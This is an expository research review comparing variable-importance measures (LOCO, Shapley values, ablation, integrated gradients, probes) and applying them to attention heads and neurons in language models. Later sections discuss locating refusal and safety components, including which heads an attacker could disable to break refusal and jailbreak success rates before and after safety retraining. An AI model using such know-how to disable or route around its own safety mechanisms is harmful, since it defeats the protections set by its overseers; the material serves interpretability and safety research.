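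Verdinelli and Wasserman call these effects "correlation distortion". If only X₁ has an effect, its LOCO drops to zero once it has an exact copy, while its Shapley value shrinks with each copy added. This shrinkage can change a ranking. Suppose one predictor explains a variance of 1 and an independent one explains 0.4. Adding a copy of the first lowers its Shapley value to 0.5, which is still above 0.4. A second copy lowers it to 0.33, and the independent predictor moves into first place, although the outcome depends on the same things as before.

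However, in the examples with identical predictors, no measure computed from the data can show whether X₁ is in the equation that generates Y. With ten identical predictors, the settings β = 9, γ = 0 and β = 0, γ = 1 both give Y = 9X₁ + ε. The data are the same, so X₁ must get the same score in both settings. Its LOCO is 0 and its Shapley value is 8.1. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the data can't identify the importance of X₁ here. They would rather have a measure that reveals this than one that gives a definite number, but they call the choice a matter of opinion.

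Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection to efficiency doesn't depend on correlation. Suppose Y = X₁X₂ plus noise, where the two predictors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Neither predicts anything alone, but together they explain a variance of 1. Dropping either one loses all of it, so each has a LOCO of 1 and the scores add up to 2. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, which add up to 1, but no single removal reduces the explained variance by 0.5. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect importance to be additive when predictors interact. They also find it hard to say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, whereas a LOCO of 7.2 is a specific loss of accuracy.

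They also ask, as critics of LMG do, why poor submodels should count. With ten predictors, half of the weight falls on submodels of four or fewer, and most of these would predict badly. But submodels can reveal information that both the full model and the single-predictor models miss. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) studies the model Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are correlated. If all variances are 1 and the correlation is about 0.71, X₃ explains 0.5 alone and adds 0.5 when it enters last. But it adds 1.5 to a model that contains only X₂, because it completes the product and carries information about X₁. This raises its Shapley value to 0.58, above both of the other figures. Whether the extra credit is useful depends on whether anyone might have to predict without X₁.

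Fitting all these submodels also takes a lot of computation, whereas LOCO requires one extra model per predictor. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) proved that a random sample of subsets can replace the full sum, but the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of observations. For a large dataset, that can mean fitting thousands of models.

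### Axioms without correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own. A predictor should score zero if and only if the best prediction doesn't depend on it. Its score should not change when only its correlation with the other predictors changes. In a linear model, the score should equal the squared coefficient.

In linear models, the first of these combines Feldman's exclusion and inclusion, so Shapley values fail it for the same reason as LMG. The second rules out ordinary LOCO as well. The third is debatable, as they admit, and it makes the ranking depend on units. The measure in their earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), avoids this dependence because it also includes the predictor's variance.

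A measure that satisfies all three is decorrelated LOCO, which is what LOCO would be if the predictor kept its effect but were independent of the others:

decorrelated LOCO(j) = E*[(μ(X) − μ*₋ⱼ(X))²] / var(Xⱼ)

The stars refer to an imaginary population in which Xⱼ is independent of the other predictors. This population contains combinations of predictor values that are rare or absent in the real one, so the analyst has to guess their outcomes. In one simulation, Y depended only on X₁, but another predictor was roughly 3X₁². The data therefore had no cases in which X₁ was large and the other predictor was small, and the estimate of decorrelated LOCO was much too low.

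Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain." As a compromise, they recommend dividing ordinary LOCO by the part of the predictor's variance that the other predictors can't explain. In a linear model this recovers the squared coefficient, though it becomes zero divided by zero if another predictor is an exact copy. In nonlinear models it still depends on correlation. It did better than the Shapley value in most of their simulations, but they measured closeness to a correlation-free score, and people who want to share credit among correlated predictors don't accept that goal.

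### The case for sharing credit

Williamson and Feng argue that Shapley values "clearly address the issue of correlated features". If two collinear predictors each predict the outcome well, LOCO gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that the scores differ in this way but doubt that Shapley values solve the problem.

Sharing has a clear advantage when the scores are used to decide what to discard. An analyst can safely drop any one predictor with a LOCO of zero, but dropping all of them could remove every copy of a vital one. With squared error, the analyst can drop any number of predictors together if their Shapley values are exactly zero. An extra predictor never makes the best prediction worse, so no term in the Shapley average can be negative, and an average of zero means that the predictor adds nothing to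 any submodel.

Iooss and Prieur recommend using Shapley values to find which inputs of a computer simulation an engineer can hold fixed. They include inputs whose Shapley values are close to zero as well as those at exactly zero, which is riskier. If 100 predictors are identical, each gets 1% of the total, and an analyst who dropped them all as negligible would lose everything they explain.

Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, defend sharing with a medical example. Researchers often judge genetic data by how much it improves a prediction from age, tumor stage and other clinical variables. The improvement is often small, partly because the clinical variables already carry much of the same information, so a small improvement doesn't show that the genes have little to do with the disease. But a hospital that always records the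 clinical variables needs to know the improvement when deciding whether to pay for a genetic test, and LOCO measures that.

Van de Wiel and colleagues don't think equal averaging is enough either. Genes can affect tumor stage, but the reverse is unlikely, so they use asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that put causes before their effects. With genes, tumor stage and one confounder, three of the six orders remain. In the three-predictor example, this method gives X₁ its correct causal share whether X₁ causes X₂ or X₂ causes X₁. However, it requires the analyst to know the direction of causation and give up the symmetry axiom.

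### Removing an input from a trained model

LOCO and the Shapley values above describe the best possible predictions from a population. People also use Shapley values to explain a single output of a model they have already trained, such as a bank's decision to reject a loan. The model f needs a value for every input, so an analyst must fill in the inputs outside the coalition. There are two common ways to do this:

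conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) given that the inputs in S have their observed values]

marginal: v(S) = E[f(observed values for S, random values for the rest)]

The conditional method fills in missing values that are typical given the known inputs. If a person is tall, it tends to fill in a high weight. The marginal method draws the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the known inputs. Statisticians also call the conditional method observational and the marginal method interventional.

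Another option is to replace missing inputs with a fixed baseline, but the result can depend on arbitrary choices. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model with a baseline of zero. For a male applicant, gender gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1.

When inputs are independent, the conditional and marginal methods agree. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows how they differ for a linear model with two inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

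conditional φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

marginal φ₁ = β₁x₁

If β₁ = 0, β₂ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and both inputs equal 1, the conditional scores are 0.45 and 0.55, while the marginal scores are 0 and 1. This is the same dispute over exclusion, applied to a trained model. The conditional method gives credit to the first input, which the model ignores, because knowing that input changes the expected output. For the same reason, this credit does not violate the dummy axiom.

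Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each method suits a different purpose. Marginal values are true to the model because they depend on how it uses its inputs, while conditional values are true to the data because they also reflect how the inputs are related. In one example, a linear model predicted deaths among 25,535 people without using their body mass index. Marginal values gave the index no credit, but conditional values gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model did use. Crediting the index would be misleading in a description of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor find out whether a model relies on a sensitive attribute through inputs that correlate with it.

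Two of their experiments illustrate the distinction. In the first, they ranked each applicant's inputs to a loan model, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more. This was almost guaranteed, because an input's marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change from setting that input to its average.

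In the other experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, which tends to pick a few predictors from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking at every cutoff. The lasso was partly responsible for this gap, because marginal values also spread credit more widely when they trained a model that divides its coefficients among correlated genes.

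### Impossible inputs

The marginal method often tests a model on combinations that don't occur. Rozenfeld gives the example of age and having a driver's license. Drawing these independently may produce a ten-year-old with a license. No training example shows what the output should be for that input, so the model's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

The effect on the scores can be extreme. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data, and consider three models: f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = 10x₁ − 9x₂. They give the same output on every case that can occur. If both inputs equal 1 and each averages 0 over the data, the marginal scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9), while the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5) for all three models. The marginal scores correctly reflect the different formulas, but those differences never affect a real prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*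 (2026), a review of these methods, reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values in risk management because marginal values can be implausibly large when inputs are highly correlated.

Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values on causal grounds. As Rozenfeld explains their argument, a program's inputs are separate from the things they represent. Changing the age in a computer file doesn't change whether the person has a license, so the marginal average is the effect of setting some inputs and leaving the others alone. Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional method fundamentally flawed. With two inputs, its scores are the average of what we would get if the first caused the second and if the second caused the first, even when neither causes the other. This is a good reason not to treat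 conditional scores as causal effects, but it is a weaker objection when the purpose is to find out which inputs carry information about the output.

Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem, which more data or a better model could reduce. That may be true of rare combinations, but no amount of data will include an impossible one. The conditional method avoids impossible inputs but requires estimating, for every coalition, how the inputs depend on each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both difficulties as serious and concludes that Shapley values generally don't serve their purpose as explanations. That conclusion seems too broad, since marginal scores can still describe a formula and conditional scores shared information.

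### Which parts are a matter of definition?

Critics and defenders of Shapley values disagree about what "important" should mean, but neither side denies the other's mathematical results. The critics have shown that averaging doesn't remove the effects of correlation, and that the axioms don't make Shapley values the right measure for every purpose. The defenders have shown that LOCO can give a score of zero to every member of a group that is jointly essential.

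The statistician Art Owen distinguished three meanings of importance in a talk at SAMO 2022, a conference on sensitivity analysis. A predictor may affect the outcome causally, it may affect a fitted model's output, or omitting it may make the fit worse. In the mortality example, body mass index clearly doesn't affect the model's output, but this doesn't settle whether it affects mortality causally.

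Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, choose the measure by the decision it will inform. They recommend LOCO for deciding whether to collect another measurement, and Shapley values for dividing credit among measurements of the same underlying thing. Their simulations include proxies, which are predictors that have no effect themselves but correlate with one that does. A proxy's true LOCO is zero, but its true Shapley value can be positive. They therefore say that giving Shapley credit to a proxy "is not an error", and they count an estimate as wrong only if it differs from the true value of the measure it estimates.

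They also tested whether the predictors in the equation received the highest scores. With LOCO, 94% to 99% of them did on average when the outcome was linear or depended on thresholds. With Shapley values, about 98% did for a more complex nonlinear outcome and the two newest prediction models, but those tests used only ten predictors because larger ones would have taken too much computation. The design favored Shapley values because every coefficient was 1, which in the linear case always makes a proxy's true share smaller than that of any predictor in the equation. With unequal coefficients, a proxy can rank higher, as X₁ does under LMG in the three-predictor example.

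## What do these debates imply for heads, neurons and features?

Most of the statistical dispute carries over to neural networks once we match up the parts.

| In a regression | In a network |
|---|---|
| A row of data | A prompt |
| A predictor | The output of a head, neuron or feature |
| The outcome | The behavior score |
| The fitted equation | The rest of the network, with its weights frozen |
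| Dropping a predictor and refitting | Ablating a component without retraining |
| The predictors in a submodel | A coalition of intact components |

Researchers can run experiments on a network, which removes some of the statisticians' difficulties, but others remain and one gets worse.

### Removal without refitting

LOCO measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is refit without a predictor, whereas ablation leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose two heads always produce equal outputs and later layers use only the first. Retraining without the first head could make later layers use the second instead, with no loss of accuracy, so the first has a LOCO of zero. But ablating the first head without retraining removes the whole effect.

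If the intact model already predicts as well as possible, ablation increases squared error at least as much as LOCO does. The ablated model is only one way of predicting from the remaining components, while refitting finds the best way. Verdinelli and Wasserman distinguish the two ideas as population importance and algorithmic importance. A company that plans to delete a head and retrain the rest needs something like LOCO, because a single ablation could badly overstate how much accuracy it would lose.

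Freezing the network also avoids one kind of instability. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when predictors are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and put every predictor in order all at once. Retraining with a new random seed can change which of two similar predictors a model relies on, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The theorem doesn't rule out a ranking of the heads in one frozen network, because that ranking doesn't have to survive retraining, but it gives reason to doubt that the ranking would hold for a second network trained from another seed.

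Correlation matters less in a frozen network than in a regression. Suppose the behavior score is a + b, the sum of the outputs of heads A and B, and the two outputs correlate at 0.99 across prompts. On every prompt, removing A lowers the score by exactly a, removing B lowers it by exactly b, and removing both lowers it by a + b, so there is no shared term to divide between them. A shared term arises when later computation makes the effect of one head depend on the other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that such interactions vanish if, over the range the experiment covers, the score is a linear function of what the components write, plus a constant. Two heads with nearly identical outputs therefore need not be redundant. Redundancy can also occur between heads whose outputs are weakly correlated, if a later layer needs only one of them.

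### Components that determine each other

The problem of impossible inputs gets worse inside a network. Statisticians can avoid creating an impossible input, such as a ten-year-old with a driver's license, by filling in a missing value with one that is typical given the others. But as Li and Janson point out, the components of a network nearly determine each other. The value of almost any neuron can be worked out from the other neurons in its layer.

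If the other neurons determine a neuron's value exactly, the only replacement consistent with them is the original value. Inserting that value changes nothing, so every neuron would get a score of zero. Researchers therefore have to insert a value that conflicts with the rest of the network's state. Nearly every ablation puts the network in a state that no prompt would produce, so the score depends partly on how the network responds to that state.

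### Experiments in place of assumptions

Researchers also have advantages that most statisticians lack. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that they know a network's causal structure completely, down to each weight. Within one pass through the network, a head in layer 5 can influence a head in layer 9, but not the reverse, and heads in the same layer can't influence each other. Researchers can also read every internal value and intervene as often as they like.

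This removes much of the uncertainty behind the dispute over exclusion, the rule that a predictor with a coefficient of zero should get no credit. In the earlier three-predictor example, the right share for X₁ depended on whether X₁ causes X₂ or the reverse, which the regression data can't show. If X₁ and X₂ are heads in layers 5 and 9, a researcher can change X₁ and measure the effect.

Grömping notes that an analyst who knows the right order of the predictors in advance can give that order all the weight. Layers provide only part of such an order, because the 32 heads within one layer of Llama-3.1-8B have no order among themselves. Layer order therefore can't determine how to split credit between two heads in the same layer.

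### Direct and total effects

Suppose a head in layer 5 acts only by changing a head in layer 9. Whether it counts as important depends on whether the layer 9 head may respond to the experiment. We can define two effects of removing a component:

total effect = intact score − score when later components respond to the removal

direct effect = intact score − score when all other components keep their original outputs

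The layer 5 head has a direct effect of zero, but its total effect can be large. Under exclusion, a statistician would have to choose whether to credit the head, but a researcher can report both effects.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates the distinction between direct and total effects with a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy. The direct effect is the harm from the drug alone, and the total effect is the overall change in risk for women who take it. The two effects could have opposite signs.

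Ablation measures a component's total effect on an output word. McGrath and colleagues estimated the direct effect by passing the component's own output through the model's output layer, keeping the final rescaling step fixed. They compared the two measures for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, presumably because they prepare information for later layers to use. In many other layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. When they ablated one layer, later layers made up for part of the loss, about 70% of it in the middle of the network.

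This compensation is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple calculation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then later components have supplied the other 0.3. Self-repair therefore has some of the effect of refitting a statistical model, even though the network's weights stay fixed. But it can use only mechanisms the network already has, so ablation is still not equivalent to LOCO.

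A direct effect can also depend on the values at which we hold other variables. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we withhold aspirin, as when the patient is untreated, but it does have one if we give the patient aspirin with or without the drug. Similarly, a head can have no effect while another head is intact and a large effect once the other head is removed.

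Papers use different terms for the results of nearly the same experiment. McGrath and colleagues call the result of ablating a component its "total effect", because they start from a change in that component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* calls it an "indirect effect", because it starts from a change in the prompt, and the component is one of the routes by which that change reaches the output.

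### A toy network with four heads

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree when we know everything about a network. Heads A, B and C have outputs a = 1, b = 0.6 and c = 0.35, and the behavior score is

score = min(1, a + b) + c

The first term is the smaller of 1 and a + b. A and B therefore increase refusal through a shared route, whose contribution is capped at 1, while C has its own route. A fourth head, D, writes a vector of length 5 that no later part of the network uses. With all heads intact, the score is 1.35. Removing a head means setting its output to zero. No head influences another, so direct and total effects are equal here.

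| Measure | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 5 | D, A, B, C |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | C, then A, B and D tied |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| Single ablation | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | A, C, then B and D tied |
| Restoring one head alone | 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| Shapley value | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | A, C, B, D |

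**Magnitude** measures the size of a head's output, whether or not anything uses it. Head D ranks first because its output vector is five times as long as A's.

**Gradient times activation** multiplies a head's output by the slope of the score at the network's current state. Since a + b is 1.6, well above the limit of 1, a slight change in A or B has no effect and both slopes are zero. C has a slope of 1 and gets a value of 0.35. These values are accurate for slight changes but are a poor guide to removal, since removing A lowers the score by 0.40.

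**Integrated gradients** averages the slope while all the heads grow together from zero to their full outputs. When they reach a fraction t of their outputs, a + b equals 1.6t, which hits the limit at t = 0.625. A and B therefore have a slope of 1 for the first 62.5% of the way and zero after that:

A: 1 × 0.625 = 0.625

B: 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375

The scores add up to 1.35, but they depend on the path. If B grew to its full output before A started, B would get 0.60 and A only 0.40.

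**Single ablation** measures how much the output drops when one head is removed and the others stay. Removing A lowers it by 0.40, because B still supplies 0.6. Removing B changes nothing, because A fills the route by itself. B and D therefore both score zero, although B could supply more than half of what A does and D supplies nothing.

**Restoring one head alone** starts with every head set to zero and measures the effect of turning one back on. B now scores 0.6. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this kind of reversal with logic gates. When either of two inputs is enough to produce an output, restoring one has an effect but removing one doesn't. When both are needed, the reverse is true. A and B are close to the first case.

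In real models, the two directions can give similar rankings or almost unrelated ones. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues compared them using outputs from counterfactual prompts instead of zeros. The rank correlation over all heads was 0.996 for a grammatical agreement task in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differed by one word. It was 0.10 for a year-range completion task in GPT-2 XL, where the prompts differed more.

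**Shapley values** depend here on which of A and B enters first. A adds 1 if it enters before B and 0.4 if it enters after. B adds 0.6 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second:

A: (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.70

B: (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.30

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the full 1.35, but they rank B and C in opposite orders. Integrated gradients turns all the heads up together, while the Shapley value switches them on one at a time and averages over every possible order. Neither procedure happens when the network runs, so we can't look inside it to see which split is correct.

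Removing A and B together lowers the score by 1.0, although their single-ablation losses add up to only 0.40. This matters when someone uses a ranking to choose a set of heads. If a researcher can keep only two heads, the best pair is A and C, which preserves the full score of 1.35, while A and B would preserve only 1. An attacker who can disable two heads would do the most damage by choosing A and B, which leaves 0.35, while disabling A and C would leave 0.60. No ranking can have both pairs at the top, so the right order of B and C depends on whether the aim is to preserve the behavior or to find what would break it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, draw the same distinction for real models, where the components that can support a behavior may differ from those whose removal disables it.

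### Who gets the credit when one head is a backup?

Changing one detail of the toy network shows why experiments can't settle how to divide credit. Suppose B now produces nothing while A is intact and 0.6 once A is removed. The intact score is still 1.35. Removing A still lowers the score by 0.40, removing B still leaves it unchanged, and removing both still lowers it by 1.0. Every coalition has the same score as before, so the ablation scores and Shapley values are unchanged.

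Yet the two networks work differently. A and B are both active in the original network, while in the new one A alone produces the behavior and B is a backup. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases to a puzzle from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, neither throw made the difference by itself. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it seems clear that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. A measure that depends only on the coalition scores must divide the credit the same way in both cases.

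Direct effects do distinguish the two networks. If we hold B at zero in the backup version, removing A causes the full drop of 1.0, of which self-repair normally hides 0.60. *Slaying the Hydra* uses a related method, which averages over experiments that hold various later components fixed. It tests the method on a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives a gift. Under ordinary patching, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the primary heads 0.14. With later components held fixed, the primary heads scored higher, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backup heads.

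That ranking better describes what the intact network does, but it can be the wrong one for safety. Holding B at zero makes B look as useless as D, although B would preserve part of the refusal if an attack disabled A. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network. When they do, no score built from those three quantities can distinguish them. On the same task in GPT-2 small, removing three primary heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57. Removing them along with eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

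McGrath and colleagues asked whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates after an ablation. This is a question about what "responsible" should mean, so knowing every weight doesn't answer it.

The toy network exaggerates the problem. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found backups in large language models, but had not yet demonstrated a case in which several active components were each sufficient on their own. Effects often add up at least partly, so a redundant head usually has some measurable effect of its own. But a ranking can be wrong even if no score is exactly zero. If removing B had an effect of 0.05 instead of zero, B would still rank below C, and removing A and B together would still do far more damage than you would expect from their separate scores.

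Researchers can sometimes avoid dividing the credit between heads A and B by treating them as one component. Removing the pair causes a drop of 1.0, restoring it alone causes a gain of 1.0, and its Shapley value and integrated gradients are also 1.0. But researchers first have to discover that the two heads belong together, and they can't tell that from the single-ablation scores of 0.40 and 0. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads to test, and a dictionary of 65,536 features has more than two billion pairs.

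## What can the size of a weight or an activation tell us?

In the toy network with four heads, ranking by magnitude put head D first, although no later part of the network used its output. Researchers still rank by magnitude and similar measures because these take little computation. Such measures require no gradient of the behavior score and no intervention, and weight magnitude can be calculated without running the model. Some of these scores depend on the behavior much more than others.

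| Measure | Score | How the behavior affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | Absolute value of a weight, or the average over a neuron's weights | Not at all |
| Activation norm | Square root of the sum of squared activations over a set of prompts | Choice of prompts |
| Wanda | Absolute weight × norm of its input | Choice of prompts |
| Contrast between models | Difference in activation before and after safety training | Choice of training |
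| Contrast between prompts | Difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts | Labels on the prompts |
| Probe coefficient | A neuron's weight in a classifier of prompts | Labels on the prompts |
| Projection | The part of a component's output that lies along a refusal direction | Responses that define the direction |

Weight magnitude gives the same ranking for refusal, arithmetic and grammar. Measuring activation norms on harmful prompts helps only a little, because a component that is equally active on every prompt still scores high. To pick out refusal, a measure has to compare two conditions, as contrasts, probes and projections do.

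### Weights and their inputs

A weight's effect depends on the numbers it multiplies. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used this fact to choose which weights to delete when shrinking a model. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight that connects input j to output i:

Wanda score = |w_ij| × ‖x_j‖

Here ‖x_j‖ is the norm of the input over a small sample of text. Suppose one weight is 2 and its input has a norm of 1, while another is 0.5 and its input has a norm of 10. Magnitude ranks the first weight higher, but Wanda gives the first a score of 2 and the second a score of 5. Such cases are common in large language models. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on compressing a Polish model, explains that some dimensions of their activations are consistently much larger than others. Deleting the smallest weights works well in small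 networks but poorly in large ones, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025).

The Wanda score of a weight is the norm, across tokens, of the change in output caused by deleting that weight. Output i is a sum of terms w_ij x_j, so deleting w_ij changes it by w_ij x_j on each token. The score therefore measures an ablation's immediate effect on that output, but not the resulting effect on refusal. Wanda compares a weight only with others that feed the same output, because a change of 5 in one neuron's input may matter less than a change of 1 in another's.

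If we delete two weights at once, the shared term from regression returns:

‖change‖² = w₁²‖x₁‖² + w₂²‖x₂‖² + 2w₁w₂(x₁ · x₂)

Wanda leaves out the last term. If two inputs are identical and their weights are 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, so deleting both weights changes nothing even though each has a high score. SparseGPT, another pruning method, adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. This brings it closer to LOCO but takes much more computation.

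### Do important neurons have large weights?

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks that recognize handwritten digits, each with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. They trained some networks with L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, some with L2, which penalizes their squares, and some with neither. They repeated each setting ten times, and every setting reached over 90% accuracy. They compared the average absolute value of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with the neuron's Shapley value for accuracy.

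Without regularization, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons, which was just enough for the task, and rose as the networks grew. With regularization, especially L1, it was high at every size.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that weight size is a poor guide to importance in a network with no redundant neurons, because every neuron contributes. In a larger network, some neurons become redundant, and a smaller group can dominate and develop larger weights. Regularization strengthens this pattern by pushing the weights of unneeded neurons toward zero. They add that learning rates, starting weights and the training data may also contribute.

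The removal tests fit this account. In networks with 200 neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance under regularization but only to 50% without it. Removing the other 160 did no harm to the regularized networks. The high correlation under L1 may therefore not show that weight size ranks the important neurons well. If most neurons have tiny weights and contribute nothing, separating them from the rest can be enough to produce a high correlation.

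Another possible explanation is that weight size is partly arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes the neuron's average weight but not the network's outputs. A penalty on weight size removes this freedom, because only one scaling of each neuron minimizes the penalty. In the MLPs of Llama models, some of a neuron's incoming weights can be rescaled against its outgoing weights in a similar way. Doubling these incoming weights also doubles the neuron's activation, so raw activations are arbitrary in the same way. The Wanda score of an outgoing weight stays the same, because it multiplies the doubled activation by the halved weight.

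### Comparing activity before and after safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activity changed when a model learned to be safer. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, and then to prefer harmless answers. The training only rescaled activations, so each neuron's own weights stayed the same. To compare the two versions on identical text, they had the earlier version answer some prompts and ran both versions on its answers:

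change score = √(average over tokens of (activation before − activation after)²)

They then copied the activations of the 20,000 top-ranked neurons from the safer version into the earlier one as it wrote new answers. These neurons were 3% to 6% of the total, and copying their activations recovered over 90% of the safer version's performance on a safety score. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no such effect. The effect shrank rapidly for sets of 20,000 taken from further down the ranking, so the ranking is informative at least for groups of that size.

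However, a large change score isn't specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues trained models to be helpful instead, the resulting ranking correlated strongly with the safety ranking in Llama-2, and the two sets of top-ranked neurons had about 15,000 in common. Copying those neurons' activations from the helpful version into the safe one made all three models more helpful and less safe. The change score has no sign, so it can't show whether a neuron makes the model more or less safe. Neurons that refusal depends on but that safety training didn't change also get low scores. There may be many of these, because the instruction data already included some safe answers.

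Comparing prompts requires only one model. A common score is the standardized difference:

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts − mean on harmless prompts) / standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the arbitrary scale of the activations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this score in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* on ten models that process both images and text. To avoid finding neurons that respond to a topic such as weapons but are unrelated to refusal, they labeled prompts by what the model did and kept only the harmful prompts it refused and the harmless ones it answered. But harm and refusal always occur together in the remaining data, so a neuron that responds to weapons can still score high. Comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered would better separate harm from refusal.

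### Probe coefficients are regression coefficients

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used the weights of linear probes to measure each neuron's importance. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, do the same to choose which neurons to retrain for safety. Their probe predicts whether a prompt is harmful:

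probability of harm = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here hᵢ is neuron i's highest activation on any token of the prompt, and σ converts the total to a probability. NeST fits separate probes for each layer and by default keeps neurons whose coefficients are positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

The probe is a regression with neurons as predictors, so a neuron's coefficient depends on which correlated neurons are included. Suppose the best probe gives a neuron a coefficient of 0.9, and we add two exact copies of that neuron. Any three coefficients that add up to 0.9 predict equally well. A probe with an L2 penalty gives each neuron 0.3, so copies can lower a neuron's rank, as they do with Shapley values. An L1 penalty doesn't favor any particular split, so which copy the probe keeps can be arbitrary.

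A neuron can also get a large coefficient without carrying any information about harm. Suppose one neuron's activation is harm + length and another's is −length, where length is the prompt's length and is unrelated to harm. Adding the two activations recovers harm exactly, so the probe gives both neurons the same positive coefficient, even though the second only cancels the length term in the first.

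NeST's stability tests show signs of competition. When Behrouzi and colleagues kept the language model and data fixed and changed only the random seed for training the probe, the selected sets of neurons had an average IoU of 0.77 over ten models, with a low of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B. Two sets of equal size with an IoU of 0.77 share about 87% of their neurons. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to neurons that were redundant or near the selection threshold. Changing the source of the harmful prompts gave a higher IoU, 0.90.

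NeST then groups neurons with similar activity and trains one shared update for each group. Grouping might have solved the problem of near-copies competing for weight, but it comes after selection, when the neurons that lost weight may already be gone. Retraining reduced the average success rate of attacks from 44.5% to 1.1%, or to 0.54% with a looser threshold that kept more neurons. This shows that the selected neurons are a good place to add a safety update, but the original model may refuse by other means.

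*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) raises two general objections to ranking neurons with a probe. Researchers often test a ranking with the same probe that produced it, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Probes also find information that a network encodes but doesn't always use. NeST's probe can also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones partly by subject or style, because the harmful prompts come from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a set of reasoning questions.

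### Projection onto a refusal direction

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, score attention heads and neurons by what they add to the residual stream. They start with 51 pairs of prompts that are nearly identical, such as requests to explain how to make a bomb or a model. Like Arditi and colleagues, they define a refusal direction by a difference in average activity, but they measure it during the responses and separately at each layer:

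refusal direction d = average over pairs of (activity in harmful-prompt response − activity in neutral-prompt response)

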